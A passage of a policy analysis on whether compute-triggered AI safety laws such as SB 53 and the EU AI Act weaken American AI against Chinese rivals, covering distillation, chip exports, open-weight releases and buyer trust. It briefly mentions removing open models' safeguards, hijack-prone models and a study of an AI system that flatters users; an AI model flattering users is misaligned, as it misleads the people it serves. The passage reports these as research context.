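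Epoch AI examined three ways a developer with a tenth of its rivals' compute might still compete: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods and distilling their models. Each closes the gap only if it helps that developer more than it helps its rivals.

Better methods probably don't meet that condition. A developer short of chips has a strong reason to find efficient designs and may take risks that a richer company avoids. But testing whether a new method works at large scale takes a lot of compute, and some inventions save more compute in larger training runs. Epoch thinks the richer companies are more likely to innovate faster.

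Copying a method is quicker than inventing it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, and several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. But even a developer that understood a new method at once would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leaders kept advancing. The leaders can also copy their followers, especially Chinese companies that publish their models and papers.

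Distillation, in which a "student" model is trained on another model's answers, gives the poorer developer the clearest advantage. Epoch found that small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers needed several times less initial training to reach a given score in science and over a hundred times less in mathematics, though the savings were smaller across a broader range of abilities. The student also has to be reasonably large. R1 scored 71.5 percent on a graduate-level science test, while a student with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1 percent and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8 percent.

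Epoch tentatively concludes that distillation reduces a tenfold compute gap several-fold but doesn't close it, and that none of the three routes fully makes up for the shortage. This agrees with the factor of about four implied by the seven-month average, although both figures are rough.

American companies strengthened their defenses against distillation in the autumn of 2026, which tested how important it was. Chinese companies then released no major flagship model for more than two months, 佘 notes. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5 partly because of those defenses, according to an anonymous source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

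Kimi K3.1 Pro makes it harder to argue that Chinese progress depends entirely on copying, since Moonshot improved K3 substantially after the defenses went up. Moonshot may still have collected American models' outputs earlier or found ways around the defenses. Z.ai also released GLM-5.4 in November and says it matches models three to four times its size.

### What chip exports could do to the lead

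The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, projected how much computing power the United States and China would each add in 2026 under different export policies. According to Astral Codex Ten, the United States would add 31 times as much as China without smuggling, and 10 times as much with smuggling at the usual rate. If Washington also let Nvidia sell advanced chips directly to China, the United States would add about twice as much. In one scenario with very large exports, China would add more than the United States.

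The table converts these ratios into time, using the same growth rate of 4.5-fold a year.

| Scenario for 2026 | US advantage in added compute | Equivalent time |
|---|---|---|
| No smuggling | 31-fold | 27 months |
| Smuggling at the usual rate | 10-fold | 18 months |
| Direct sales of advanced chips | About 2-fold | 5.5 months |

If the American advantage in new chips fell from tenfold to twofold, the lead over Chinese models would shrink by about 13 months, more than 150 times the 2.4 days lost to a 1 percent compliance cost. The projections cover one year's new chips, and both countries also have older chips, so the full loss would build up only if the policy lasted.

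On 15 January 2026, the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse licenses to sell chips like Nvidia's H200 to China and began judging applications case by case, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities* (2026). Exporters must certify that American customers have enough supply and must send the chips to an independent American tester. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026) adds that the sales carry a 25 percent tariff and a 50 percent cap on volume. These limits make the rule stricter than unrestricted direct sales, and its effect depends on how many licenses the department grants.

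The department then tightened the rules on chips outside China. Guidance of 31 May confirmed that a Chinese company's foreign subsidiaries also need a license to receive advanced chips, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026). The guidance did not stop Chinese developers from renting chips in other companies' data centers. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) reports that renting chips this way was crucial to the development of Kimi K3.

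A rule that took effect on 19 November restricts such rentals. Suppliers now need a license to ship American chips to a foreign data center if the center gives companies from China and other embargoed countries more computing power than about 750 H100s. On 750 H100s running at a quarter of their top speed, K3's main training run would take nearly four years. A developer might spread its work over several data centers, but that would make a single large training run much harder.

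Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. The Business Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reports that the company expects that interval to grow to a year or more if an export rule cuts off all its access to foreign computing power. The same rule could delay GLM-5.5 until 2027. These forecasts come from unnamed people, and companies may find ways around the rule. Even so, one export rule could delay a leading Chinese developer by six months, and no published estimate of SB 53's effect is nearly that large.

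### Do opponents of safety rules also favor selling chips?

Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that opponents of safety rules who fear losing to China over a 1 percent compliance cost should worry far more about chip sales to China, but that some of the loudest support those sales. His main example is David Sacks, who opposed AI safety regulation and worked to loosen export controls. Alexander adds that Nvidia lobbied hard for permission to sell its advanced chips to China.

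One argument for chip sales, as Alexander reports it, is that Chinese companies will have less reason to develop their own chips if they can buy American ones. Alexander answers that China wants independence in chips regardless and would use American ones in the meantime. The evidence is mixed. Through 2024, developers trained more than 90 percent of notable Chinese language models on Western hardware, so access to Nvidia's chips did keep them dependent, but Huawei developed its own chips throughout that period.

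Another reply is that scarcity forces Chinese engineers to become more efficient. K3's sparse design gives this some support, but efficiency has not closed the gap. The same reasoning would also imply that costly regulation makes American developers stronger, which opponents of regulation would be unlikely to accept.

Some supporters also argue that too large an American lead would frighten Beijing into a much greater effort. Alexander points out that anyone who wants to keep the lead modest can't also object that safety rules shrink it.

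The charge of inconsistency doesn't apply to everyone who opposes compute-triggered rules, and it doesn't prove that the rules are harmless. Someone could honestly oppose the rules and support selling chips to China, for example because they believe that China's dependence on American chips will matter more in ten years than the computing power it gains now. But that person accepts losing many months of the American lead in the short run for a long-term benefit, so they can't treat a delay of a few days from the rules as decisive.

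### Did the gap change when the rules took effect?

If the rules had seriously slowed American developers, the gap should have narrowed after the EU's duties began in August 2025 and SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The table uses scores from Epoch's index for 2025 and scaling01's estimate for 2026. In each row, the lower figure is the Chinese model's lag behind the American model that scored just above it, and the higher figure is its lag behind the one that scored just below it.

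| Date | Best Chinese model | Months behind | Compute-triggered duties in effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 July 2025 | Alibaba's Qwen3-235B Thinking | 3.3–4.0 | None |
| 1 December 2025 | Alibaba's Qwen3-Max | 7.5–8.2 | EU, not yet enforceable |
| 16 July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 4.4–5.3 | EU, not yet enforceable, and SB 53 |

The gap roughly doubled in the months after the EU's duties began. Chinese scores hardly rose between July and December 2025, while OpenAI and Google released much stronger models. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November, was only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1.

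The gap narrowed by about three months after SB 53 took effect. AISI found a similar change in cyber abilities. Leading open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months behind by mid-2026. By December 2026, AISI judged that the gap was roughly unchanged.

The narrowing is weak evidence that SB 53 did harm. By the same reasoning, the EU's duties would have added four months to the American lead, and the gap was even smaller in July 2025, before any of these duties applied. The measured gap also grows while Chinese developers are between releases and shrinks suddenly when one of them releases a model that catches up, so it is hard to infer a trend from three dates.

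The K3 estimate is also uncertain. At the low end of its 90 percent confidence interval, K3 would score about the same as Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025. The gap would then be about eight months and would not have narrowed since December.

In the first half of 2026, Washington also eased its policy on selling chips to China, Chinese companies rented computing power abroad, and Moonshot built a far larger model than its previous one. American companies may have been holding back their best systems. Many of the models they released early in the year were probably in development before SB 53 took effect, so any effect the law had on research would appear later.

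The United States still led after eleven months of SB 53, but that doesn't prove the law did no harm. If SB 53 had delayed American developers by six months, the gap without it would have been about 11 months in July, which is still within the range Epoch has recorded since 2023. The cost estimates imply a delay of a few days, which would be far too small to see in data this rough.

A better test would compare American developers that SB 53 covers with those it doesn't, before and after January 2026. But the law covers only about five companies, and they differ from the rest in size, money and computing power. The November export rule will make the timing even harder to interpret, because the chip shortage could widen the gap in 2027 whether or not safety rules had slowed American developers.

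## Do the rules weaken American open-weight models?

Compute-threshold rules have probably done little to weaken American open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Chinese open models overtook American ones before the rules took effect, and no major American open model with a public compute figure comes close to the 10^26 threshold in the state laws. American companies keep their best models closed mainly because they can charge for access. The rules could still do some harm in Europe, whose threshold already covers an American start-up's open model. They could also do harm by making developers fear liability that no legislature has yet imposed.

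### The shift to Chinese models

In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. Chinese models passed American ones in total downloads in the summer of 2025, and by March 2026 they led by 1.15 billion to 723 million. The table includes these totals and other measures, several from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many companies' models through one interface.

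| Measure | Date | Chinese models |
|---|---|---|
| Total Hugging Face downloads since November 2023 | March 2026 | 56% |
| New adaptations of open models on Hugging Face | February 2026 | 70% |
| Tokens processed by leading open models on OpenRouter | January 2026 | 73% |
| Most-used models on OpenRouter | Mid-July 2026 | All of the top five, six of the top ten |
| Tokens used by American firms on OpenRouter | One week in July 2026 | 57% |
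| All tokens on OpenRouter | Week to 22 November 2026 | At least 53% |

The July figures come from *China’s Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* (Gordon, 2026), and the November figure comes from *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (Yicai Global, 2026).

Downloads are a loose measure of use. Hugging Face counts every request for a model file, so automated software tests inflate the total. A company that copies a model once and serves it to a million customers adds only one download. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three-quarters of the downloads, and Alibaba's Qwen family accounts for most of the Chinese total. When Lambert and Brand compared models with others of similar size and age, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super reached 17 to 20 times the target for their class, while DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-4.7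 fell short of theirs. Large American open models can evidently still spread quickly when companies release them.

OpenRouter overstates the Chinese share of the whole market for a different reason. A company that has settled on Claude or ChatGPT usually buys from Anthropic or OpenAI directly, so OpenRouter attracts customers who shop around. Epoch AI calls OpenRouter's rankings "kinda misleading" because most people who use Claude probably don't use it through OpenRouter.

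The marketplace is also small. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that customers used 182 trillion tokens in the week of 9 November. Software agents accounted for 79 percent of tokens that month, at about $0.12 per million. If the remaining tokens cost $0.41 per million, the price human users paid, customers spent roughly $33 million that week. Anthropic alone took in about $1.3 billion a week in the third quarter.

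Counting tokens also favors cheap models. Open-weight models processed 78 percent of OpenRouter's tokens in late November, but closed models still received nearly three-quarters of the money, which implies that a token from a closed model cost about ten times as much. On the other hand, OpenRouter's count understates the use of open-weight models because it leaves out those that companies run on their own servers.

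Some well-known American firms have nonetheless shifted to Chinese models. Airbnb uses Qwen for customer service, and Coinbase said it had halved its AI spending by moving employees to Kimi and GLM models, Gordon reports. Much of the appeal is price. A million output tokens cost $50 with Claude Fable 5, $15 with Kimi K3 and about $0.87 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, built its model Composer 2 by further training Kimi K2.5 (Rush, *A technical report on Composer 2*). A Cursor employee said about a quarter of the pretraining came from the Kimi base (The Decoder, *Cursor quietly built its new coding model*, 2026). Thinking Machines, the start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, relied on Kimi much less. It trained its own model, Inkling, and used text generated by Kimi K2.5 and other open models only in the final phase (Axios, *Mira Murati's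 Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*, 2026).

It is hard to blame compute-triggered rules for the shift, given the dates. On Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers without knowing which model wrote them, the best Chinese open model passed the best American one in December 2024. The EU's duties began in August 2025, and SB 53 took effect in January 2026.

### Which duties are harder for open models?

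A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer watch for misuse, block a customer, add a filter or withdraw the model, as the developer of a closed model can. Hedlin (2026) argues for more American open models in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, but points out that users can often remove the safeguards with little effort and that developers cannot recall the copies. An industry letter hosted by Microsoft (2026) also defends open weights, but concedes that developers cannot control weights once they are released.

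A law therefore burdens open release in particular if it requires a developer to recall a model, monitor its use or answer for what other people do to it. Most duties in the four laws require none of these.

| Duty | Law | Harder to meet for an open model? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a report on each new model | Three states | No |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Three states, large developers | Only if the company promises controls that it loses on release |
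| Secure the weights | Three states (through the framework) and EU | No, since publishing them removes the need to prevent theft |
| Report serious incidents | All four | Partly, because the developer may never hear of them |
| Undergo a yearly audit | Illinois, large developers | No |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | EU | Yes |
| Restrict, withdraw or recall a model if ordered | EU | Yes |

A company can avoid the main difficulty under the state laws when it writes its framework. If it promises there to monitor every user for signs of weapons research, it can't keep that promise after publishing a covered model's weights. It can instead set separate conditions for open release. Meta did this voluntarily for Muse Glimmer, a small open model that it assessed for release under its own safety framework, according to IT-Online.

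SB 53's deadline for reporting an incident starts when the developer discovers it, so a company doesn't break the law by failing to notice what someone did with a downloaded copy of its model. This limits the burden on open-weight developers, but it also means the state may not learn about some of the most dangerous uses.

The European duty to reduce systemic risks is heavier for open models because it continues after release. If someone finds a way to make a closed model help with a cyberattack, the developer can block the method that day. The developer of an open model can fix only the next version, so it has to find more of the problems before release. It also has to assume that someone will remove the safeguards. Removing them takes far less computation than the amount that would make the modifier responsible under the Commission's guidelines, so the systemic-risk duties stay with the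 original developer.

Developers can test what a model can do without its safeguards. According to NVIDIA, Thinking Machines did this by evaluating versions of Inkling with their refusals suppressed. The extra tests cost money, but deciding what to do with a model that fails them is harder. A closed developer can release a dangerous model behind filters, while an open developer may have to remove the dangerous ability from the model or keep the weights private.

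SB 1047 would have gone further and made developers liable for some modified copies. None of the four enacted laws does so.

### Which American developers do the laws cover?

The table lists the main American developers of open-weight models and, for each, a leading open model with a usable compute figure. Epoch AI estimated the figures for OpenAI and Nvidia, and Meta published its own. The others come from applying the standard formula to the sizes and token counts that developers have reported. For Inkling, Raschka gives 41 billion active parameters and 45 trillion tokens:

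6 × (4.1 × 10^10) × (4.5 × 10^13) ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

| Developer | Open model | Training compute (FLOP) | Above EU threshold? | Is the company a large frontier developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | Probably |
| Nvidia | Nemotron-4 340B (2024) | 1.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No public sign |
| Thinking Machines | Inkling (2026) | 1.1 × 10^25 | Yes, narrowly | No public sign |
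| OpenAI | gpt-oss-120b (2025) | 4.9 × 10^24 | No | Probably |
| Google | Gemma 3 27B (2025) | 2.3 × 10^24 | No | Probably |
| Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit | Olmo 3 32B (2025) | About 1 × 10^24 | No | No |

Some newer models, including Nemotron 3 Super and Muse Glimmer, have no public compute figure. Muse Glimmer has 30 billion parameters (Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026)), so even if all of them were active, it would have needed more than 550 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP, 12 times as many as Inkling used. Smaller companies such as Reflection AI and Poolside also work on open models, but neither has a model on Epoch's mid-2025 list of those above even the European threshold.

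None of the models in the table is above the American threshold, so the state laws would not require a report on any of them. Meta, OpenAI and Google have duties under state law because of other, larger training runs, whether or not they publish these models. Nvidia, Thinking Machines and Ai2 appear to have no duties under the three laws.

In Europe, however, Inkling is over the compute threshold. Its main run was already slightly above 10^25 operations, and Thinking Machines then used more compute on reinforcement learning. The European rules have no revenue test or open-source exemption that would spare the company, so a young American firm has the full set of duties for a model it gives away. Based on The Future Society's estimates, the work would cost about €1 million, which the company can afford, but the risk of a recall order might matter more to a start-up.

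That is the clearest case of a compute-triggered rule burdening American open-weight development. The rule did not stop Thinking Machines from publishing Inkling on Hugging Face in July 2026, when the duties already applied and enforcement was weeks away. The duties also apply to Kimi K3, a larger model, although its developer, Moonshot, may be more willing to ignore them.

### Why Meta turned toward closed models

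Meta was the leading American champion of open weights until 2025. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in July 2024 that open models were the way forward and that Meta could afford to give Llama away because selling access to models was not its business. A year later he changed his position, writing in a letter of 30 July 2025 that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly (Bellan, 2025, *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models*).

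Meta also had commercial reasons to move away from open weights. *Life After Llama* reports that Llama 4 disappointed users and that critics alleged its training data contained benchmark answers. Meta then paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of the data company Scale AI and hired researchers on pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision* reports that Meta began to favor models it could keep proprietary and charge for. The first, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 with closed weights, and Meta promised open models later (Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026)).

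Meta partly fulfilled the promise on 10 August 2026, when it released Muse Glimmer. It also said it would publish the weights of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg used the occasion to criticize American "restrictions" that benefit "foreign labs".

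This is the closest Meta has come to blaming regulation, but it is weak evidence about compute thresholds. Zuckerberg made the complaint while returning to open release, in a summer when officials in Washington were considering limits on open models. Meta had refused to sign the EU's code of practice in July 2025, citing legal uncertainty, so European law may have been a consideration when it decided to keep Muse Spark closed. But that decision would not have freed Meta from the AI Act, which applies to closed models too.

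### Why other companies release little

Revenue is the simplest explanation for the other companies. Once weights are public, any cloud company can sell the model, and competition pushes the price toward the cost of computing. Hedlin notes that some open-weight developers have struggled to raise capital because investors doubt they can earn much from something free. Closed developers also worry about this price competition. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, argued after Kimi K3's release that open models slow AI development. Nathan Lambert partly agrees in his Interconnects essay on K3, since cheap open models leave the leading companies with less profit to invest, but he considers this good for society.

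Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, gives companies another reason not to release their weights. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) says the leading laboratories keep even their older models closed, partly because they fear that rivals will train on them. A rival can already collect answers from a closed model, but the developer can limit or block its account. With the weights, the rival can generate as much data as it likes and see the probability the model gives each possible next word, which teaches the new model more than the chosen word alone. Meta used this method to train Muse Glimmer from Muse Spark.

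Safety testing has delayed at least one open-weight release. In July 2025, OpenAI postponed its first open-weight model in years to run more tests, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, explained that the company could not take the weights back once they were released. It released the model, gpt-oss, the next month. Anthropic, which has never released the weights of a Claude model, raises the same concern.

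Chinese companies face many of the same incentives. Lambert thinks they originally opened their models because it was the best way for little-known companies to win users and attention, especially in Silicon Valley. A company that already has hundreds of millions of paying or loyal users gains less from giving its best model away. If that is right, repealing SB 53 would not give OpenAI or Anthropic much reason to publish theirs.

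### Can expected liability deter release?

Opponents of the rules respond to the evidence so far with a good argument that a law can discourage open release before it applies to anyone. If a legislature later makes developers responsible for misuse, a closed developer can withdraw its old models, but an open developer can't recall the copies already in circulation. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner objects to laws that would make developers "indefinitely liable for what unknown third parties later build".

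Even a small chance of such a law could deter an open release. Suppose a company expects to gain $50 million from the release but sees a 5 percent chance that it will later have to pay $1 billion for harm done with copies. Its expected loss is also $50 million, which cancels the gain. The company would never announce this calculation, and it wouldn't show up in a count of enforcement actions. A compute-triggered disclosure law could raise the perceived risk if lawyers saw it as a step toward liability, or if plaintiffs could use a company's published risk assessments against it in court.

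The timing of American releases does not fit this explanation well. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, while California's legislature was considering SB 1047, which included liability for modified models. Meta turned away from open release in 2025, after Newsom had vetoed the bill. OpenAI published gpt-oss while legislators were debating SB 53, and Inkling and Muse Glimmer came out after it took effect.

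Still, almost all the American open models released since 2025 are far smaller than their developers' best closed models. Fear of liability could be one reason, alongside concerns about revenue and distillation, because a more capable model could do more damage if misused. The rules' effect on open releases will be easier to judge when an American company has to decide whether to release the weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

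### Would restricting Chinese models help?

In July 2026 David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, argued that the greater threat to American open-source AI was a crackdown on Chinese models. Axios, as quoted by Lambert, reported that officials had considered several ways to restrict these models, including putting Chinese laboratories on a trade blacklist and holding American hosts of the models liable for security breaches. *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) reports that Sacks said treating the models as tainted by theft would "put a dagger through the heart" of American open source.

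He reasoned that once the weights are public, an American company can run the model on its own servers, change it and send no data to China. He named Cursor and Thinking Machines as companies that had built on Kimi K2.5. He was right about Cursor, which would have had to find another base model. He overstated Thinking Machines' reliance on Kimi, since it used the model's outputs but not its weights. Still, a rule against distilled or "tainted" data could have affected Inkling too.

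The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* similarly warned that restrictions would fall mainly on American start-ups and businesses that had chosen open models for the control they offer. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI were among the signatories of the industry letter defending open weights (Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026)).

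There are also arguments for restrictions. The Manhattan Institute cites tests in which Chinese models were far easier to hijack than American ones. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) considers one complaint more plausible than other objections to open weights, though heavily contested: that a state-backed rival is selling below cost to destroy an industry, which trade law calls dumping. A restriction might also help American open-weight developers win customers at home by reducing competition, but it would not help them abroad, where Chinese models would remain available.

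Sacks's argument is persuasive against a ban, but not against compute-triggered rules. A ban would apply because of where a company is based, regardless of how much compute was used to train the model. SB 53 places no duty on Airbnb for using Qwen or on Cursor for fine-tuning Kimi K2.5, and repealing it would not make either model easier or harder to use.

### Do closed developers profit from safety rules?

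Sacks also accused Anthropic of wanting to suppress competition, and others accused it of favoring a ban on open weights to protect its business, as PPC Land reports. The suspicion has some basis, because closed developers lose customers to cheap open models, and any rule that makes open release harder would help them keep those customers. Stokel-Walker notes in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (2026) that the large American laboratories were warning of danger just as Chinese models eroded their commercial edge.

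Dario Amodei answered on 27 July 2026 that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not stop criminals or foreign armies from using them. He wanted tighter controls on chip exports, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Less capable models from start-ups and universities would be exempt.

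The answer addresses the accusation about a ban but not the broader point about commercial advantage. All three of Amodei's proposals would hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Mandatory testing would also be harder on open developers if testers assumed, as they reasonably should, that users could remove the safeguards. The law firm Mishcon de Reya adds that the complaint about distillation is awkward coming from an industry that has been sued for training on allegedly pirated books.

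The safety argument can be right even if its supporters have a commercial interest in it, and its opponents have commercial interests too. Nvidia sells chips to companies that run open models, and Microsoft rents out servers for them. It is more useful to ask whether a particular rule protects closed developers from open ones.

SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, gives the company almost no such protection. The law places its heavier duties on Anthropic and a few similar companies, and none of them on the developers of Kimi, DeepSeek or Inkling. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP without a revenue test would be easier to criticize on these grounds, because it would cover Inkling.

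## Can safety rules help sell a country's AI?

Safety rules could make a country's AI more competitive, but there is little evidence so far that compute-triggered rules have won American developers any customers. In surveys, people say they would trust AI more if someone checked it. Yet some well-known American companies have moved work to cheap Chinese models, even though such models did badly in security tests. Protection against losses, such as the theft of a leading model, is a more promising benefit, but nobody appears to have measured it.

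Supporters of safety rules make several separate claims about competitiveness, and the evidence for them differs.

| How rules might help | What would improve | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers trust products that someone has checked | Market share and adoption | Strong in surveys, weak in experiments and purchases |
| Rules spur innovation that offsets their cost | Capability or profit | Good for more innovation, mixed for profit, and all from environmental rules |
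| Common rules stop companies from competing by cutting corners | Reliability of American models | Plausible, but untested in AI |
| Early rules prevent harsher ones after an accident | All three kinds of competitiveness | Conjecture |
| Required security prevents the theft of model weights | Capability gap | Conjecture, though the possible benefit is large |

### The Porter hypothesis

The best-known argument that regulation can help business comes from environmental economics. In 1991, Harvard Business School professor Michael Porter argued that strict environmental rules often improve competitiveness. Ambec, Cohen and colleagues (2011) explain his reasoning in *The Porter Hypothesis at 20*. Pollution is often wasted material, so a company that has to pollute less may discover a cheaper way to make its product. If the rule sets the result and lets the company choose the method, the savings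 may cover some or all of the cost of compliance.

Economists have split the hypothesis into three versions. In the weak version, well-designed regulation leads to more innovation, whether or not that innovation is profitable. In the strong version, the innovation often more than covers the cost of the regulation, so productivity or profit rises. In the narrow version, flexible rules work better than rules that prescribe a technology.

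Critics object that a company seeking profit would already have made any change that saved it money. Porter replied that companies do not always make the best choices. For example, managers may put off an investment because its costs come before its benefits, and a legal deadline can force them to act.

Ambec and colleagues consider the weak version fairly well established. In one study of American manufacturing, a 1 percent rise in pollution-control costs was associated with a 0.15 percent rise in research spending, but not with more patents. *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis*, which pooled 58 papers, also found that environmental regulation increased green innovation.

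The evidence for the strong version is mixed. In a survey of more than 4,000 businesses in seven countries, regulation led to innovation that improved business results, but not by enough to outweigh the direct cost of the rules. In a study of 17 industries in Quebec, productivity fell in the first year after rules tightened, but gains in the third and fourth years more than made up for it.

In *The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness*, Cohen and Tubb (2018) collected more than 2,000 estimates of this impact from 103 publications. The most common result was no statistically significant effect. Positive effects were more likely for whole countries and regions than for individual companies.

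Strong companies tend to do better than weak ones under new rules. The OECD's *Productivity growth, environmental policies and the Porter Hypothesis* found that the most productive fifth of firms gained from tighter environmental rules while the least productive half lost. Some of an industry's gain can also come from weak firms closing. *Can Environmental Regulation Enhance Productivity?* (Lu and Pless, 2025) found this in China, where a rule from the late 1990s raised productivity by 5 percent among regulated firms in less polluting industries.

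*Let's not forget Porter's Hypothesis when regulating AI* (Chatterjee, 2023) applied the hypothesis to AI. SB 53 fits it because the law's heavier duties probably cover five of the world's most advanced developers, the kind of company that gained in the OECD's data, and because it lets each of them choose its own safety methods.

The comparison with factory regulation is weakest on its most important point, that complying with a rule can benefit the company. A factory that wastes less solvent saves money, but testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon doesn't make the next model cheaper to train. Some safety work does improve the product. For example, a model that resists hijacking is more useful to a company that lets the model read its email. But developers can already charge for that improvement, so they have a reason to make it without a law.

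A closer parallel to SB 53 is the Toxics Release Inventory, which makes American factories publish how much toxic material they release. Ambec and colleagues report that companies lost market value, on average, on the day the first figures came out. Those with the largest losses later cut their emissions the most, and further cuts raised the value of companies' intangible assets. SB 53 also relies on publication, but safety frameworks contain no common figure like the pounds of toxic material that let investors compare factories.

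The same literature partly supports opponents of regulation. Ambec and colleagues conclude that strict rules probably push some polluting business to countries with looser ones, but the effect does not appear large enough to be the main influence on trade or investment.

### Common rules and cutting corners

A company that is open about its model's faults can lose out to one that says nothing. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues point out in *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) that published limitations are useful to competitors, regulators and people who want to sue. If every company has to publish them, being open is no longer a disadvantage.

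If OpenAI stopped publishing model reports to save time, Anthropic and Google might feel pressure to do the same. SB 53 removes that option for models above its compute threshold. It cannot remove competitive pressure from Moonshot, whose models are probably too small for the law to cover. Common rules may keep American companies from undercutting one another on safety, but they give those companies no direct advantage over China.

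Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that countries gain no lasting lead by dismantling safety oversight. If he is right, repealing the rules would not help America much, but keeping them would not necessarily help either.

### Stated trust

Advocates of safety testing often say it would speed up adoption. Tech Policy Press' *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety* argues that organizations won't use AI they can't trust, and that testing could make them more certain of how a model will behave.

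Survey evidence supports the first half of that argument. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* and found that 83 percent would be more willing to trust an AI system that had safeguards such as accuracy monitoring, human oversight or legal rules. For assurance by an independent third party, the figure was 74 percent, the lowest of the eight measures in the survey. The accounting firm KPMG, which sells assurance services, helped fund the research, but the university team conducted it independently.

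The University of Melbourne and KPMG found that people who considered AI regulation adequate also trusted AI more (a correlation of 0.67) and used it more (0.45). The 0.45 correlation means that opinions about regulation account for about a fifth of the variation in use.

Those correlations do not show that better laws create trust, because 83 percent of respondents knew of no law or policy on AI in their own country. Many were probably expressing general optimism or pessimism about AI. About 70 percent of people in India, Nigeria and China thought the rules were adequate. A third or fewer agreed in France, Germany and Ireland, where the AI Act was already law but most of its requirements had not yet taken effect.

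The appeal of safety also varies by country. In an experiment with 14,239 people, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that people were more likely to choose a proposed AI rule if its aim was safety. The increase was 22 percentage points in the United Kingdom and 17 in the United States, but only 3 in India and 1 in China. Participants were choosing policies rather than products, but if their preferences carry over to products, a reputation for safety would help American companies less in India than in the United Kingdom or the United States. India is a large market where American companies compete with Chinese ones.

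Experiments on behavior give less reason to expect a commercial benefit. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025), 520 people imagined investing an inheritance with the help of an adviser. Some had a human adviser. The others had an automated adviser, either one with no quality label, one certified by a reliable agency, or one whose behavior mathematicians had proved correct. The certification and the proof had almost no effect on people's trust or on how much they invested. Learning whether the investment had succeeded or failed changed their trust much more.

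Warnings have a similarly limited effect. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with an AI system that tended to flatter them. Labels warning of this slightly lowered their trust in the system but hardly changed how much its advice influenced them. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) reports that earlier research on trust labels is divided. One explanation is that labels work best for systems people find moderately trustworthy and add little for those they already strongly trust or distrust.

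Programmers are using AI more but trusting it less. The Letter Two's *Developer Confidence in AI Is Dropping, Even as Use Rises* (2025) reports that in a year, the share of developers using or planning to use AI rose from 76 to 84 percent, while the share who distrusted its accuracy rose from 31 to 46 percent.

### What buyers have chosen

A hospital or bank may choose AI differently from an individual, because it has lawyers and can be sued. In *Assuring Intelligence*, Nguyen, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, bases the commercial case for safety rules on such buyers. He argues that independent checks helped American aviation become a world leader, although airlines at first opposed having to report safety problems. He expects a similar effect in AI, with Chinese models winning where price matters most and independently tested ones earning more in health care, finance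 and government.

Nguyen gives no sales figures. Certification helps manufacturers sell aircraft because airlines can't legally fly uncertified ones, but no country requires imported AI models to comply with SB 53.

Companies that have publicly described their purchases mostly chose on price and quality. DoorDash gives Kimi "lower-level work" in coding, and its technology chief told Gordon that the result was better and cheaper. That work and Airbnb's use of Qwen for customer service are both fairly routine, as Nguyen would predict. Siemens's use of Qwen in industrial software fits his prediction less well, because a failure there could be expensive.

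The buyers chose Chinese models even though, in tests cited by the Manhattan Institute, Chinese models were far easier to hijack than American ones. A million output tokens from Z.ai's GLM-5.2 cost $4.40, less than a tenth of Claude Fable 5's price. A customer has to value safety very highly, or need the extra capability, to pay that difference.

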